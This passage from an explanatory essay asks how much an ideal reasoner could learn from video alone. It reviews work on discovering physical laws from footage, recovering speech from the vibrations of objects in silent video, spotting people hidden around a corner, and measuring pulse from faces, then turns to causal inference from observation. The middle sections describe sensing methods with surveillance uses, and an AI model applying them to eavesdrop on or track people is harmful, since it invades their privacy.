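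The objection is too harsh on the program, because searching for formulas in noisy measurements is difficult, and the post's author pointed out that a person would take years to do it by hand. But it is right about the webcam claim, because a machine working from webcam video would have to choose the variables itself, and that is much of the work.

In 2022 Boyuan Chen, Lipson and others took up this missing step in a paper on discovering variables hidden in experimental data. Their program estimated from video how many variables a system needs. A single pendulum needs two, an angle and its rate of change, and a double pendulum needs four. But the number doesn't identify the variables, because replacing the angle with a stretched or bent version of itself leaves the count the same. The velocity condition rules out such replacements.

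### Choosing from a list

A simpler approach is to give the program a list of possible laws. *Physics-Grounded Motion Forecasting via Equation Discovery for Trajectory-Guided Image-to-Video Generation* (Feng, Wong and colleagues, 2025) used an existing tracker to follow points in a video and kept the ones that moved most. The program then searched for formulas that gave each point's position at each moment, starting with the best matches from a bank of 129 equations, mostly from the Feynman lectures on physics.

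The researchers report that the program recovered the correct formulas for springs, pendulums and projectiles. But they had added 13 equations to the bank by hand, including ones for oscillators and projectile motion, so the search could start very near the answer. Each formula also describes a single motion from particular starting conditions, while a law would have to cover other starting conditions too.

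IRIS separates choosing the law from measuring its coefficients. Khanbayov and colleagues paired each of eight kinds of motion with an equation from a fixed bank, then tested several ways of identifying the kind of motion from five frames of a clip. An image-recognition network trained on labelled clips was right 99.3% of the time. General models that handle images and text were right 65% of the time when they chose directly, and 73% when they first described the motion in words. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones would probably do better.

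The 99.3% is less impressive than it sounds. The network averaged its description of the five frames, so it had no information about their order and could not have measured velocity or acceleration. It probably recognised the apparatus instead. The collection also has ten takes of every set-up, and the researchers split the clips at random, so nearly every test clip would have had close copies in the training data.

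Measuring the coefficients was harder. One version of the program had to predict several frames ahead instead of one. For two colliding pendulums, this raised the average error in the rope length from 1.1–3.0 metres to more than 100 metres, and to 741 metres in the worst case. The equations assume a constant coupling, and small errors in it grew with each predicted frame. Damping was hard to measure in every kind of motion.

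Sharing one model between clips improved the estimates of gravity, but the average error for a half-metre pendulum rose from 0.51 to 22.06. Wang and colleagues came within 3% by training on several release angles from the same collection, so the recordings must contain enough information, and the failure was in the method.

Khanbayov and colleagues also found a case in which prior knowledge was mistaken for a result. An earlier program appeared to measure gravity without error in two sets of falling-ball videos because its starting value was 9.81 and a programming mistake prevented it from changing any physical coefficient. The same mistake left its length estimate for a 0.45-metre pendulum off by 95 metres. The program's developers had published an estimate of 0.51 metres for the same pendulum, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

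### Searching for the equation in a video

*Pixel2Phys* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the work. It uses four copies of a language model, GPT-4o by default. One extracts variables from the video, one looks for an equation, one tests the equation by simulating it, and the fourth chooses what to change based on the results. If the equation looks promising but the variables are noisy, the system can extract the variables again, favouring values that agree with the equation. This addresses the problem at the start of this section, that the coordinate and the law depend on each other.

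To find an equation, the system builds a library of possible terms, such as x, x², xy and sin x, and looks for a small set that reproduces the measured rates of change. With two coordinates and all polynomial terms up to degree three, each of the two equations has ten possible terms, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets. Choosing the right set therefore takes at most 20 bits, not counting the coefficients. This search is far smaller than one through all computable laws.

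The researchers tested the system on simulated videos of five moving objects. It learned from the first 200 time steps and then predicted 1,000. In four cases it found all the correct terms in the equation of motion, although it sometimes added a wrong one. In the fifth case, a glider, it missed at least one correct term and included three wrong ones, yet its equation accounted for 99.95% of the variation in the predicted path. It predicted the glider's path better than the paths in three of the four cases where it found all the correct terms. Accurate long-term prediction is therefore weak evidence that the equation is correct, at least for a single path.

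For spreading chemical patterns and similar phenomena, the system treats the brightness of each pixel as the variable. Its equations for four simulated patterns stayed accurate throughout the test. But the researchers had given it tools for calculating the specific kinds of spatial change that appear in such equations, including a rare one that the fourth pattern requires. An older program did almost as well on that pattern.

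The real recordings were harder. Li and colleagues used six videos of swirling fluids and oscillating chemical reactions, each with fewer than 300 frames. The test was also weaker, because they trained the system on each whole video and then tested how well it could reproduce the same video from its first frame. It had a lower error than the other methods, but this does not show how well its equations would predict new footage. They also report that the system recovered gravitational laws from real videos with cluttered backgrounds.

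It is hard to say how much physics the system started with. An existing program picked out moving objects, and the system took the centre of each as its position, so it did not have to discover that the scene contained objects or that position mattered. GPT-4o had also been trained on a great deal of physics and might have recognised some of the equations. But the system still performed well when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with smaller models, which suggests that much of its success came from the tools and the library of terms.

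## How much can be recovered from faint traces in ordinary footage?

The pendulums and balls in those experiments moved across many pixels. Video also records changes far too small for people to see, some of them caused by things outside the frame. Researchers have used such changes to recover speech, heartbeats and the movements of people behind a wall.

### Sound from a silent video

A sound wave is a rapid change in air pressure, so it pushes lightly on everything it reaches. Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014), in *The Visual Microphone*, recovered music and speech from silent high-speed video of objects including a bag of crisps and a potted plant. The sound moved these objects by about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). In one test, with the camera 2 metres away and zoomed in so that each millimetre covered 17.8 pixels, the objects moved by only 0.002 to 0.029 of a pixel.

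A movement much smaller than a pixel still changes the brightness values in the file. Suppose the edge between a dark area of brightness 50 and a bright one of brightness 200 runs through a pixel. If the edge shifts by a hundredth of a pixel, that pixel's brightness changes by 1.5. The random noise in a single pixel can easily be larger than this, so a program has to combine many pixels to detect the movement.

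The program first breaks each frame into small wave-like patterns of light and dark, at four sizes and two orientations. When the object moves, these patterns shift along their cycles by an amount roughly proportional to the movement. The program measures each shift relative to a reference frame, usually the first. It then averages the shifts across the image, giving more weight to places with strong texture because measurements from blank areas are mostly noise. Signals from different orientations can cancel out, so the program lines them up in time before adding them. This gives one number per frame, and after some filtering these numbers can be played as sound.

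The frame rate limits the highest pitch the program can recover. At 2,200 frames per second, it can recover frequencies up to 1,100 Hz, which is enough for intelligible speech. The researchers filmed at 2,000 to 20,000 frames per second. On six sentences recovered from video of a bag, their method averaged 0.69 on an intelligibility scale from 0 to 1. A laser instrument aimed at the same bag averaged 0.73, but it needed reflective tape on the bag. The researchers also recovered noisy but comprehensible speech from a bag filmed in daylight through soundproof glass, 3 to 4 metres away.

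Conditions in most of the tests were easier than everyday ones. The sounds ranged from the level of an actor's stage voice to that of a jet engine at 100 metres, and the researchers used photography lamps and a heavy table that kept out other vibrations. The signal also depended on the object, and a brick gave almost none.

An ordinary camera takes only 30 or 60 frames per second, but most phone sensors have a rolling shutter, which records the rows of each frame one after another, so each row captures a slightly later moment. To recover sound, Davis and colleagues filmed a bag of sweets with a consumer camera at 60 frames per second. Each frame had 720 rows recorded 16 microseconds apart, a rate of 61,920 measurements per second, although 30% of them are lost between frames. Each row's exposure lasted 1/2000 of a second, which limited the recovered sound to about 2,000 Hz. In a review of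 the code released for their paper, *The Visual Microphone*, Bonneel found that it does not include the rolling-shutter version and that some of the high-speed videos produced errors.

### Stiffness from vibration

The same tiny movements can reveal what an object is made of. Objects vibrate at natural frequencies that depend on their shape, stiffness and density. Davis, Bouman and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Vibrometry*, used these frequencies to estimate material properties from video. For a thin round rod clamped at one end:

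E / ρ = C × f² × L⁴ / d²

Here E is the material's stiffness, ρ is its density, f is the frequency, L is the rod's free length, d is its diameter, and C is a known number for each type of vibration. Davis's dissertation *Visual Vibration Analysis* (2016) reports stiffness estimates close to the manufacturers' figures, with the largest discrepancies for 15-inch rods of aluminium and steel. A 1% error in L causes a 4% error in the result. The frequency gives only the ratio of stiffness to density, so the reasoner must get the density from another source.

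An ordinary camera can capture low-frequency vibrations. On a flight, Davis wedged a phone against the window with a kitchen sponge and filmed the wing. The video showed a vibration at 2.5245 Hz, about 2% below the reported value of 2.584 Hz. This is only one clip, but nobody had arranged the lighting or the vibration.

### Changes smaller than one brightness step

All these methods rely on averaging. If N measurements have independent random errors of typical size σ, their average has a typical error of σ/√N. Averaging 100 pixels reduces the error to a tenth, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to a hundredth. In simulations of the visual microphone, Davis and colleagues found that the signal-to-noise ratio grew in proportion to the size of the movement and to the square root of the number of pixels.

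Averaging many readings can reveal changes smaller than the steps in which a camera records brightness, but only if there is some noise. Suppose the true brightness is 100.1 and the camera rounds to whole numbers. Without noise, it records 100 every time, so averaging more readings doesn't help. With random noise that has a standard deviation of half a step, about 21% of the readings are 101 or higher and 12% are 99 or lower, so the average is about 100.1. Averaging about 3,300 readings reduces the random error to a hundredth of a step.

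Bouman, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *Turning Corners into Cameras*, used averaging to detect people hidden around a corner. The floor beside the corner receives a little light from the hidden area. A spot close to the line of the wall receives light from only a thin slice of that area, while spots further round the corner receive light from more and more of it. If θ is the angle around the corner, the floor's brightness is:

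brightness at θ = light from the visible side + sum of the hidden light from angle 0 to θ

The difference in brightness between neighbouring angles gives the light from one slice of the hidden area. The program subtracts the average frame to remove the floor's own pattern, then calculates these differences. A person walking behind the wall appears as a line that moves from one angle to another.

The signal was less than 0.1% of the floor's brightness, and the reconstructions covered a range of a tenth of a brightness step. Across three cameras, the noise in a single pixel ranged from 0.8 to 5.2 steps, and a phone was the noisiest. To measure a change of 0.1 steps with an error of 0.02, the best camera would need to average 1,600 pixels and the phone about 68,000, assuming independent noise. A video frame has well over 68,000 pixels.

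The method worked indoors and outdoors, on carpet, tile and brick, and even as rain began to fall. It showed how many people were moving, their direction from the corner, and how fast that direction changed. It did not give their height or shape, because each slice combines all the light from floor to ceiling. The program subtracts the average frame, so it misses anyone who stands still throughout the video unless it has other footage for comparison. Using both edges of a doorway, the method could also estimate distance, but with large errors.

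Newer work attempts much more detailed reconstructions. In *Soft Shadow Diffusion (SSD)*, Raji and Murray Bruce (2026) recovered the three-dimensional shape of a hidden object from one photograph of its blurred shadow on a wall. In most of the laboratory tests, the light came from a monitor 1.08 metres from the wall, with the object in between. Their neural network was trained on about 260,000 simulated examples. They found that the shapes stayed accurate even with a lot of background light, and credited the network's strong prior. But such a prior can also produce a convincing shape that the shadow does not support. When the object was flat, the network produced a four-legged table, presumably because its training data contained many tables and few flat objects.

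In *A Renderer-Enabled Framework for Computing Parameter Estimation Lower Bounds*, Sambasivan, Coulter and colleagues (2026) calculated how precise such estimates can be. They used computer graphics software to find out how much the pixels change when a hidden object moves slightly. If the change is small compared with the noise, no unbiased method (one whose estimates are correct on average, wherever the object is) can locate the object precisely.

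Suppose that moving the object 10 cm changes the brightness of 10,000 pixels by 0.1 each, and that each pixel has independent noise of 2. The standard error of any unbiased estimate is then at least about 2 cm. A Bayesian reasoner with a good prior may do better, but the extra precision comes from the prior. The calculation assumes that the software has an accurate model of the whole scene.

### Errors that averaging leaves in

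The square-root rule fails when measurements share an error. If each pixel has an independent error of size σ and all of them share an error of size τ, the typical error of the average is:

√(τ² + σ²/N)

If each pixel has independent noise of σ = 2 and all pixels share an error of τ = 0.05, averaging 10,000 pixels gives an error of 0.054, and averaging a million only reduces it to 0.050. In a real video, a flickering lamp or a slight change in exposure produces shared error because it affects many pixels at once. Bouman and colleagues traced some of the false lines in their reconstructions to other shadows on the floor.

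Averaging can also remove part of the signal if different places move differently. *Local Visual Microphones* (Shabani, Samadfam and Sadeghi, 2018) found that parts of an image vibrate differently, sometimes with a delay because sound takes time to travel. Combining the parts more carefully improved the recovered sound, and the delays were used to estimate where the sound came from. *Hearing the Drum Through Its Shape* (2026) reports that simple averaging over many surface points performs poorly on objects that respond weakly to sound or ring strongly at their own frequencies. That work measures speckle, a grainy pattern usually made with laser light, so it doesn't show what can be recovered from ordinary footage.

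### Pulse in daily life

Measuring a pulse from video of a face is a good test of these methods because researchers have tried it on hundreds of hours of video from everyday phone use. Each heartbeat briefly increases the blood in the skin. Haemoglobin, the red pigment in blood, absorbs more green light than red or blue, so the skin's colour changes very slightly with each beat. A program averages the colour over the face and looks for a regular rhythm.

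Acharya, Saakyan and colleagues (2025), in *The reliability of remote photoplethysmography under low illumination and elevated heart rates*, tested eight programs that estimate heart rate from video, using 180 one-minute recordings. The 45 participants, aged 18 to 32, were filmed at rest and after exercise, in bright and dim light. The best program was off by 1.1 beats per minute on average, compared with 10.8 for always guessing the average heart rate. On an older collection of videos, the same program was off by 11.8, worse than the 9.7 from guessing. Five of the eight programs did significantly worse at raised heart rates, while dim light had less effect. Several neural networks trained on older collections also failed on the new videos.

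In *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life*, Liao, Di Achille and colleagues (2025) tested a Google system that estimates heart rate from eight seconds of video recorded when someone unlocks a phone. In the laboratory, 77.7% of clips produced a reading that the system rated as reliable. In daily life, 43.1% of 158,471 clips did. The daily-life rate was 58% for people with the lightest skin, 45% for the middle group and 25% for people with the darkest skin. Darker skin contains more melanin, which absorbs light and leaves a weaker signal.

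The average heart-rate error in daily life was only 4.83%, or 3.6 beats per minute, but this excludes the clips that the system rejected. More than half of the daily-life clips gave no usable answer. Rejecting doubtful clips is sensible for a health monitor, which can wait for a better one, but a reasoner with a single clip does not have that option.

The system also combined at least 20 readings to estimate each person's resting heart rate for the day. If the errors were independent, averaging 20 readings would reduce an error of 3.6 beats per minute to about 0.8. The daily estimates differed from a wearable tracker's by 3.6. The comparison is loose, because resting heart rate is a different quantity from the heart rate in a single reading and the tracker has its own errors, but the daily figure shows no sign of that reduction. *Motion-Based Confidence Score to Support the Practical Application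 of rPPG Methods* identifies two likely sources of shared error in pulse readings, movement and outside light, which it says often cause false alarms in health monitoring.

### What the recording has lost

Some information never reaches the file. If a camera takes 30 instantaneous frames per second, vibrations at 10, 20, 40 and 440 Hz can all produce the same sequence of recorded positions. The reasoner can choose between them only if it already knows something about the vibration. A rolling shutter helps because it records different rows of the image at different moments.

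A long exposure loses information in a different way, by blurring fast vibrations. Indoors, a camera may expose each row for 1/60 of a second. A 440 Hz vibration completes more than seven cycles in that time, and the blurring leaves only about 4% of its apparent movement. The rolling-shutter method would then have very little signal to use. Davis and colleagues think the low frame rates of old silent films, roughly 12 to 26 per second, and their poor image quality leave too little information to recover sound.

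Once a pixel saturates at its maximum value of 255, more light doesn't change it. Averaging a million saturated pixels can't show how bright the scene was. The same happens in deep shadow, where pixels stay at zero.

Compression discards small differences that viewers are unlikely to notice, which are often the ones these methods need. If two scenes produce the same compressed file, no later processing can distinguish them, by the data-processing inequality. Compression also introduces errors that neighbouring pixels share, so averaging removes them less effectively than it removes sensor noise.

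How much compression damages these traces depends on the format and the signal. Most of the corner videos were compressed, and even the phone's recordings showed the main features of a person's path. The visual microphone results also came from compressed files, according to MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory that hosts the data. But those files were in Motion JPEG, which compresses each frame separately, and one speech recording still took up 13.3 gigabytes. The results are therefore weak evidence about web video, which is usually compressed much more heavily.

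### When small differences grow

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially, so a cause too small to see can have a visible effect. If two double pendulums start a micrometre apart and the gap doubles every second, they are about a millimetre apart after ten seconds. If the reasoner knows the law of motion exactly and nothing else disturbs the pendulums, it can infer their starting positions more precisely from the later frames than from the first.

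The same growth soon makes prediction impossible. If the reasoner knows a pendulum's position to within a micrometre, the uncertainty grows to about a metre after 20 seconds. A camera ten thousand times more precise, able to locate the pendulum to within the width of an atom, would extend the prediction by only 13 seconds. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, calls this a logarithmic return on better measurement. It gives the example of weather forecasts, which are worse than guesses based on the local climate when they look more than about ten days ahead. Intelligence can't remove this limit, because quantum effects and outside disturbances always leave some uncertainty.

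The reasoner may still be able to predict averages, such as how often a pendulum will flip over. But Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably.

Reconstructing the past can be just as hard, often because of friction. Suppose a pendulum loses half its swing every minute. After 20 minutes, a 10 cm difference between two possible starting swings has shrunk to a tenth of a micrometre. A reasoner that sees only the end would need to measure that difference to work out how the pendulum started.

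### Finding a trace without knowing its cause

The designers of all these systems supplied the link between the hidden fact and the pixels, either through known physics or through training examples. Davis and colleagues knew that sound moves objects, and Bouman and colleagues knew how a wall blocks light. The neural networks that measure pulse learned from videos paired with readings from a medical sensor, without a written theory of blood. Raji and Murray Bruce describe earlier systems that also learned from examples, and these count the people in a room from its shadows without knowing the room's layout.

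A reasoner without this help would first have to notice the trace, which takes surprisingly little extra data. If the designers know exactly which pattern to look for, a signal three standard deviations above the noise may be convincing. A reasoner checking a million wrong patterns would find about 1,350 that reach this level by chance. Requiring 4.75 standard deviations cuts the expected number of false matches to about one and, by the square-root rule, takes only 2.5 times as much data. For 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, the same standard takes about 15 times the original amount of data, but testing them all at a billion a second would take 4 × 10¹³ years. Prior knowledge therefore reduces the computing needed far more than the footage needed.

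Explaining a trace must also save more bits than the explanation adds. Suppose a hidden person in the corner video changes 10,000 pixels by 0.1 each, with independent noise of standard deviation 2. A hypothesis that correctly predicts this change saves about 18 bits per frame, or 540 bits per second at 30 frames per second. If it takes 100,000 more bits to describe than a hypothesis that treats the floor as plain noise, the savings cover those extra bits in about three minutes, ignoring the bits needed to specify the person's movements. A Solomonoff reasoner could therefore find the trace worth modelling even though no human viewer would see it.

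An ideal Bayesian reasoner might not conclude that there was a person behind the wall, because a shorter hypothesis, that faint bands of shadow move across the floor, could predict the pixels just as well. The case for a hidden person is much stronger if people sometimes walk out from behind the wall just as the bands reach its edge. The reasoner can then predict when someone will appear, which the shorter hypothesis cannot do without an added rule that links the shadows to people.

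The reasoner could connect sound to its source in a similar way, without hearing it. A high-speed video might show a person's mouth moving and two bags of crisps trembling in time with it. If one bag is a metre further away, it trembles about 3 milliseconds later, or six frames at 2,200 frames per second. The reasoner could infer that something travels outward from the mouth and, with a calibration, work out its speed. At 30 frames per second the delay is less than a tenth of a frame, so the reasoner would also need to work out that the camera records its rows at different times.

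The pulse is harder to explain because the heart is hidden. The reasoner could discover that faces change colour about once a second and that the rhythm speeds up after running. It could predict both without knowing whether the cause was a pump in the chest or a pigment in the skin that brightens and fades by itself. To find out, it would need other footage, such as an operation that shows a beating heart or a lecture that explains how the heart works.

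## Can watching alone show what would happen if someone intervened?

A reasoner that can predict how faces change colour after a run might still not know what would happen if someone slowed the heart with a drug or painted over the skin, because ordinary footage of faces shows neither intervention. The drug would also slow the colour changes, but the paint would not affect the heart.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

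The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with an invented drug. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. Among patients who take the drug, all the resistant ones survive and all the others die. Doctors usually give it to people with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant patients have high blood pressure.

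| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many survive among those who took the drug, and among those who didn't? | 74% and 32% |
| Doing | How many would survive if everyone took it, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Imagining | How many of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug? | 2% |

The drug looks helpful because most of the people who take it had good chances anyway. A longer recording of the clinic would only make the 74% and the 32% more precise.

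The recording could still show what would happen if everyone took the drug, provided that it includes each patient's blood pressure and the viewer knows that the doctors based their choices on nothing else that affects survival. Patients with high blood pressure make up 23.75% of the population, and all of them survive if they take the drug. Among the others who take it, 1.6% survive. Weighting the two groups by size gives 0.2375 × 100% + 0.7625 × 1.6%, or about 25%, which is correct. But the viewer has to learn from some other source how the doctors made their choices.

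Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that information from one level is almost never enough to answer every question at the next. For the step from seeing to doing, there are no exceptions. Whatever system produced the recordings, another possible system would produce the same recordings but respond differently to some intervention. In one such system, a single hidden variable sets everything in the scene, so a hidden schedule both opens the hand and brings the apple down. The footage would look the same, but forcing the hand open at an unscheduled moment would leave the apple in mid-air.

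The word "almost" applies to the step from doing to imagining. If a switch is on or off at random and a lamp simply copies it, experiments settle every question about what would have happened otherwise. But a causal system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of these exceptions, just as a dart has zero probability of hitting one exact point. The proof assumes a finite number of variables and no causal loops. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) extends the result to infinitely many variables. It also shows that no statistical test could verify an assumption strong enough to justify the step from doing to imagining in general, even when the order in which the variables take their values is known.

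The theorem guarantees that a rival exists, but the rival may be far-fetched. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, because fairly mild assumptions can rule out many rivals. A Solomonoff reasoner makes such assumptions through its prior. A schedule for every hand and every apple should take far more bits to describe than a rule that unsupported apples fall. The prior helps much less when the rival is as simple as the true explanation.

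### Two pointers on a machine

Suppose a webcam films a machine with two pointers and a hidden linkage between them. X and Y are the pointers' distances from the middle of their dials, and both are zero on average. In one model, X drives Y:

X has variance 1, and Y = 0.8X + noise of variance 0.36

In the other, Y drives X:

Y has variance 1, and X = 0.8Y + noise of variance 0.36

All the random quantities are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), and the noise is independent of the driving pointer. For now, each frame is a separate snapshot.

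In the first model, the variance of Y is 0.8² × 1 + 0.36 = 1, and the average of X times Y is 0.8. The reversed model gives the same values. Nothing else distinguishes one pair of Gaussian quantities with zero averages from another, so the two models are observationally equivalent. The reversed slope is 0.8, not 1/0.8 = 1.25, as one might expect from rearranging the equation. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) gives the general formula, in which b is the original slope:

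reversed slope = b × variance of X / (b² × variance of X + variance of noise)

Suppose someone now sets pointer X to 2 by hand. If X drives Y, the average of Y becomes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If Y drives X, setting X overrides the linkage, and the average of Y stays at 0. The footage also fits a third model, in which a hidden wheel drives both pointers and setting either one does not move the other.

A Bayesian reasoner can't choose between the first two models by watching. Both give each pair of positions the same probability density:

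p(x, y) = exp[−(x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.72] / (1.2π)

The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for every frame, as it was for the apple in the closed cabin, so odds of 3:1 are still 3:1 after a billion frames. Setting X to 2 once gives an average of 2.1 bits of evidence for the first model if the first is true, and 5.7 bits for the second if the second is true. Repeating this ten times gives at least 21 bits on average, enough to turn even odds into about two million to one in favour of the true model.

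In this example the reasoner knows the numbers in both models. If it has to estimate them, the odds between the two directions can change even when the best-fitting model in each direction fits the data equally well. Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2023), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, use a prior that treats the distribution of the cause and the mechanism linking it to the effect as independent. A model with the wrong direction may fit the same data only if its distribution and mechanism happen to match each other, which the prior makes improbable. The method did well on a wide range of test data, although it can make mistakes and assumes that there is no hidden common cause. Dhir and his co-authors say that it offers little benefit for linear relationships, so it would not help much with the pointers.

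### Clues in the noise

The tie between the pointers depends on the bell curve. Suppose instead that X jumps at random between −1 and 1, and the noise between −0.6 and 0.6. The variances are still 1 and 0.36, and the correlation is still 0.8. But there are now only four possible pairs of positions:

| X | Y | Y − 0.8X | X − 0.8Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.12 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.84 |
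| −1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.84 |
| −1 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 0.12 |

If X drives Y, the noise is Y − 0.8X, which is equally likely to be 0.6 or −0.6 whatever X is. If Y drives X, the noise has to be X − 0.8Y, which is small when Y is far from the middle and large when Y is near it. This dependence on Y violates the assumption that the noise is independent of the driving pointer, so X must drive Y.

This is the idea behind LiNGAM, the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, which Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) explains why a correlation test would miss the clue. In the table, X − 0.8Y has zero correlation with Y, although the two are clearly not independent. They would be independent only if both X and the noise were Gaussian.

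LiNGAM assumes linear effects, independent non-Gaussian noise, no causal loops and no hidden common causes. Ni warns that measurement error can disrupt the method, and that nearly Gaussian noise gives little information in a small sample. Video is likely to have both problems. The camera adds error to every measured position, and averaging over many pixels makes that error more nearly Gaussian. Many physical disturbances also tend to be nearly Gaussian because they are sums of small independent shocks.

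Other assumptions can replace non-Gaussian noise. If the reasoner knows that the random influences on the two pointers have equal variance, the driver is the pointer that varies less, since the other has its own noise plus the driver's influence. Ni points out that this comparison depends on the units of measurement. A pointer closer to the camera varies more in pixels, so the reasoner would need to calibrate the measurements first.

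A third pointer can also help. If two pointers move independently of each other but both are correlated with the third, the third cannot be driving either of them, unless two influences cancel exactly.

### Clues in the timing

The order of real video frames gives the reasoner another clue. If pointer Y always moves a tenth of a second after pointer X, Y's movement can't cause X's, because causes don't come after their effects. But X's movement might not cause Y's either, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. To conclude that X moves Y, the reasoner must also assume that no hidden cause moves X first and Y later.

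The camera also has to be fast enough. Suppose lamp A sets off lamp B a sixtieth of a second later, and B sets off lamp C a sixtieth after that. All the flashes are very short and fall on the ticks of a clock that ticks 60 times a second. A camera that takes 30 instantaneous frames a second records every other tick. When A flashes on a recorded tick, the camera misses B and catches C in the next frame. When A flashes on an unrecorded tick, the camera catches only B. In the footage, A appears to set off C directly, and B appears to have nothing to do with either.

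*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (2016) describes how dropping every second time step changes the apparent causal structure. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Chronological Causal Discovery with Signal Processing* that both classical and recent methods are sensitive to the sampling rate and the length of the stretch of data they analyse.

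Evidence of causal structure can survive a low frame rate. *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series with Proxy Variables* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that can recover the full causal structure by using a variable's later recorded value in place of the one the recording missed. This should work better for a swinging pendulum, whose position depends on its earlier positions, than for a lamp that goes dark immediately when switched off.

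### Disturbances from outside

Sometimes an unplanned event, called a natural experiment, does what an experimenter would have done. If a bird lands on pointer X and pushes it to 2, the response of Y is as informative as if a person had moved the pointer.

Comparing days with and without a disturbance can show which pointer drives the other, even if the disturbance doesn't set X to a known value and everything is Gaussian. Suppose a draught shakes pointer X on some days, raising its variance from 1 to 4 without changing the linkage. If X drives Y, the best slope for predicting Y from X stays at 0.8 on draughty days, while the slope for predicting X from Y rises from 0.8 to about 1.10. If Y drives X, the slope for predicting X from Y stays at 0.8, while the slope for predicting Y from X falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

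This works only if the draught affects Y through X alone and nothing else relevant changes on the same days. A draught that shook both pointers could mislead the reasoner. The pointers' positions may not show whether that happened, so the reasoner needs some knowledge of draughts or a view of the room.

### Watching other people experiment

*Do generative video models learn physical principles from watching videos?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes a common argument against learning physics from video. The argument is that a machine that only watches can't intervene and see what happens, as a child playing with toys can, so telling correlation from causation is a "nearly impossible task" for it. The researchers leave the question open but are optimistic about what machines could learn by predicting future frames.

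The argument leaves out the many videos of children playing with toys. Even the footage Motamed and colleagues recorded shows a kettlebell and a piece of paper falling onto pillows, and dominoes falling with and without a rubber duck in the way.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) made a similar point about text in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. The results of an experiment are still evidence about an intervention when someone reads about them instead of doing the experiment, and the same is true for a machine that learns from the internet.

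The viewer has to assume that people's choices are unrelated to other causes of the outcome. The doctors in the drug example act on their patients, but footage of them is misleading because they choose whom to treat by a symptom linked to survival. Similarly, if people stack only the boxes that feel solid, a viewer may conclude that all boxes are safe to stack. Video of someone choosing boxes by coin toss would be better evidence.

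Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a machine could learn how to experiment from passive data. They trained a neural network to imitate an expert in simulated systems of five variables, A to E. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to raise a chosen variable. In the training data, D never affected E. The researchers then tested the network on systems where E depended most strongly on D. The network identified this dependence through its own experiments and scored close to the maximum.

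In another test, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, was given four worked examples of experiments to find which feature of an object mattered. It could apply the strategy to a feature that had never been the answer in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Both models could choose their own experiments during the test, and further trials with the five-variable systems showed that observing alone was not enough. The study is therefore good evidence that passive data can teach a model how to experiment, but it doesn't show that a viewer has no need to experiment.

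Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, studied machines that have to answer from records alone. In 50 simulated worlds, a hidden cause made X and Y tend to move in opposite directions, although raising X actually raised Y. Xun trained small language models to predict the results of interventions, then gave them records from each world:

| Records supplied | Correct direction | Reversed | Nearly flat |
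|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions on X | 41 | 4 | 5 |
| Half interventions, half observations | 18 | 19 | 13 |
| Observations only | 7 | 29 | 14 |

The failures with observations alone are not surprising, since those records do not determine the causal direction. The mixed records also contained labeled interventions, and adding observations would not make an ideal Bayesian reasoner worse off. Doubling the number of interventions in the mixed set did not solve the problem, but removing the observations produced the correct direction in seven of nine worlds. This suggests that a machine could watch many experiments and still copy a misleading correlation from footage without interventions.

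A video archive also contains people explaining causes in words. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) attributes language models' causal knowledge to scientific text whose writers understood the systems they described. A reasoner could learn from recorded lectures in the same way if it assumed that the lecturers are usually right.

### A science that mostly watches

Astronomers have learned a lot with very few interventions. Nobody has moved a planet to see how the others respond. A rare exception came in 2022, when NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened the time it takes to orbit its larger companion by about half an hour.

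The sky provides many natural experiments. The planets orbit the Sun at different distances, and Jupiter's moons repeat the pattern on a smaller scale, so astronomers could work out how the time an orbit takes depends on its size. In the 1670s the Danish astronomer Ole Rømer noticed that eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io came later as the Earth moved away from Jupiter, and concluded that light takes time to travel. The solar system is also unusually easy to interpret, because there is almost no friction and the Sun pulls on each planet far more strongly than the other planets do. Astronomers found Neptune because the small deviations that remained were clear enough to point to it.

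Astronomers had much that a webcam lacks. They chose where to point their telescopes, compared records over centuries and used the width of the Earth's orbit to measure the distances of stars. They also relied on experiments on the ground. Cavendish's balance let them express the masses of the Earth and the Sun in kilograms, and chemists heated known elements to learn which lines each produces in starlight. Using these results assumed that the same laws hold in the laboratory and in the sky. A reasoner with only a webcam view of an orchard has no laboratory results to use, while one with all public video has many.

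### Scenes that look alike

In *Physically Viable World Models* (May 2026), Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues simulated scenes that look nearly the same but behave differently because properties such as density, friction and viscosity vary. In some, a ball rolls down a ramp into a tower of blocks, jelly walls or a cup of liquid. In others, a robot pushes a wall or pours from a glass. The researchers then tested three kinds of model on scenes from this collection.

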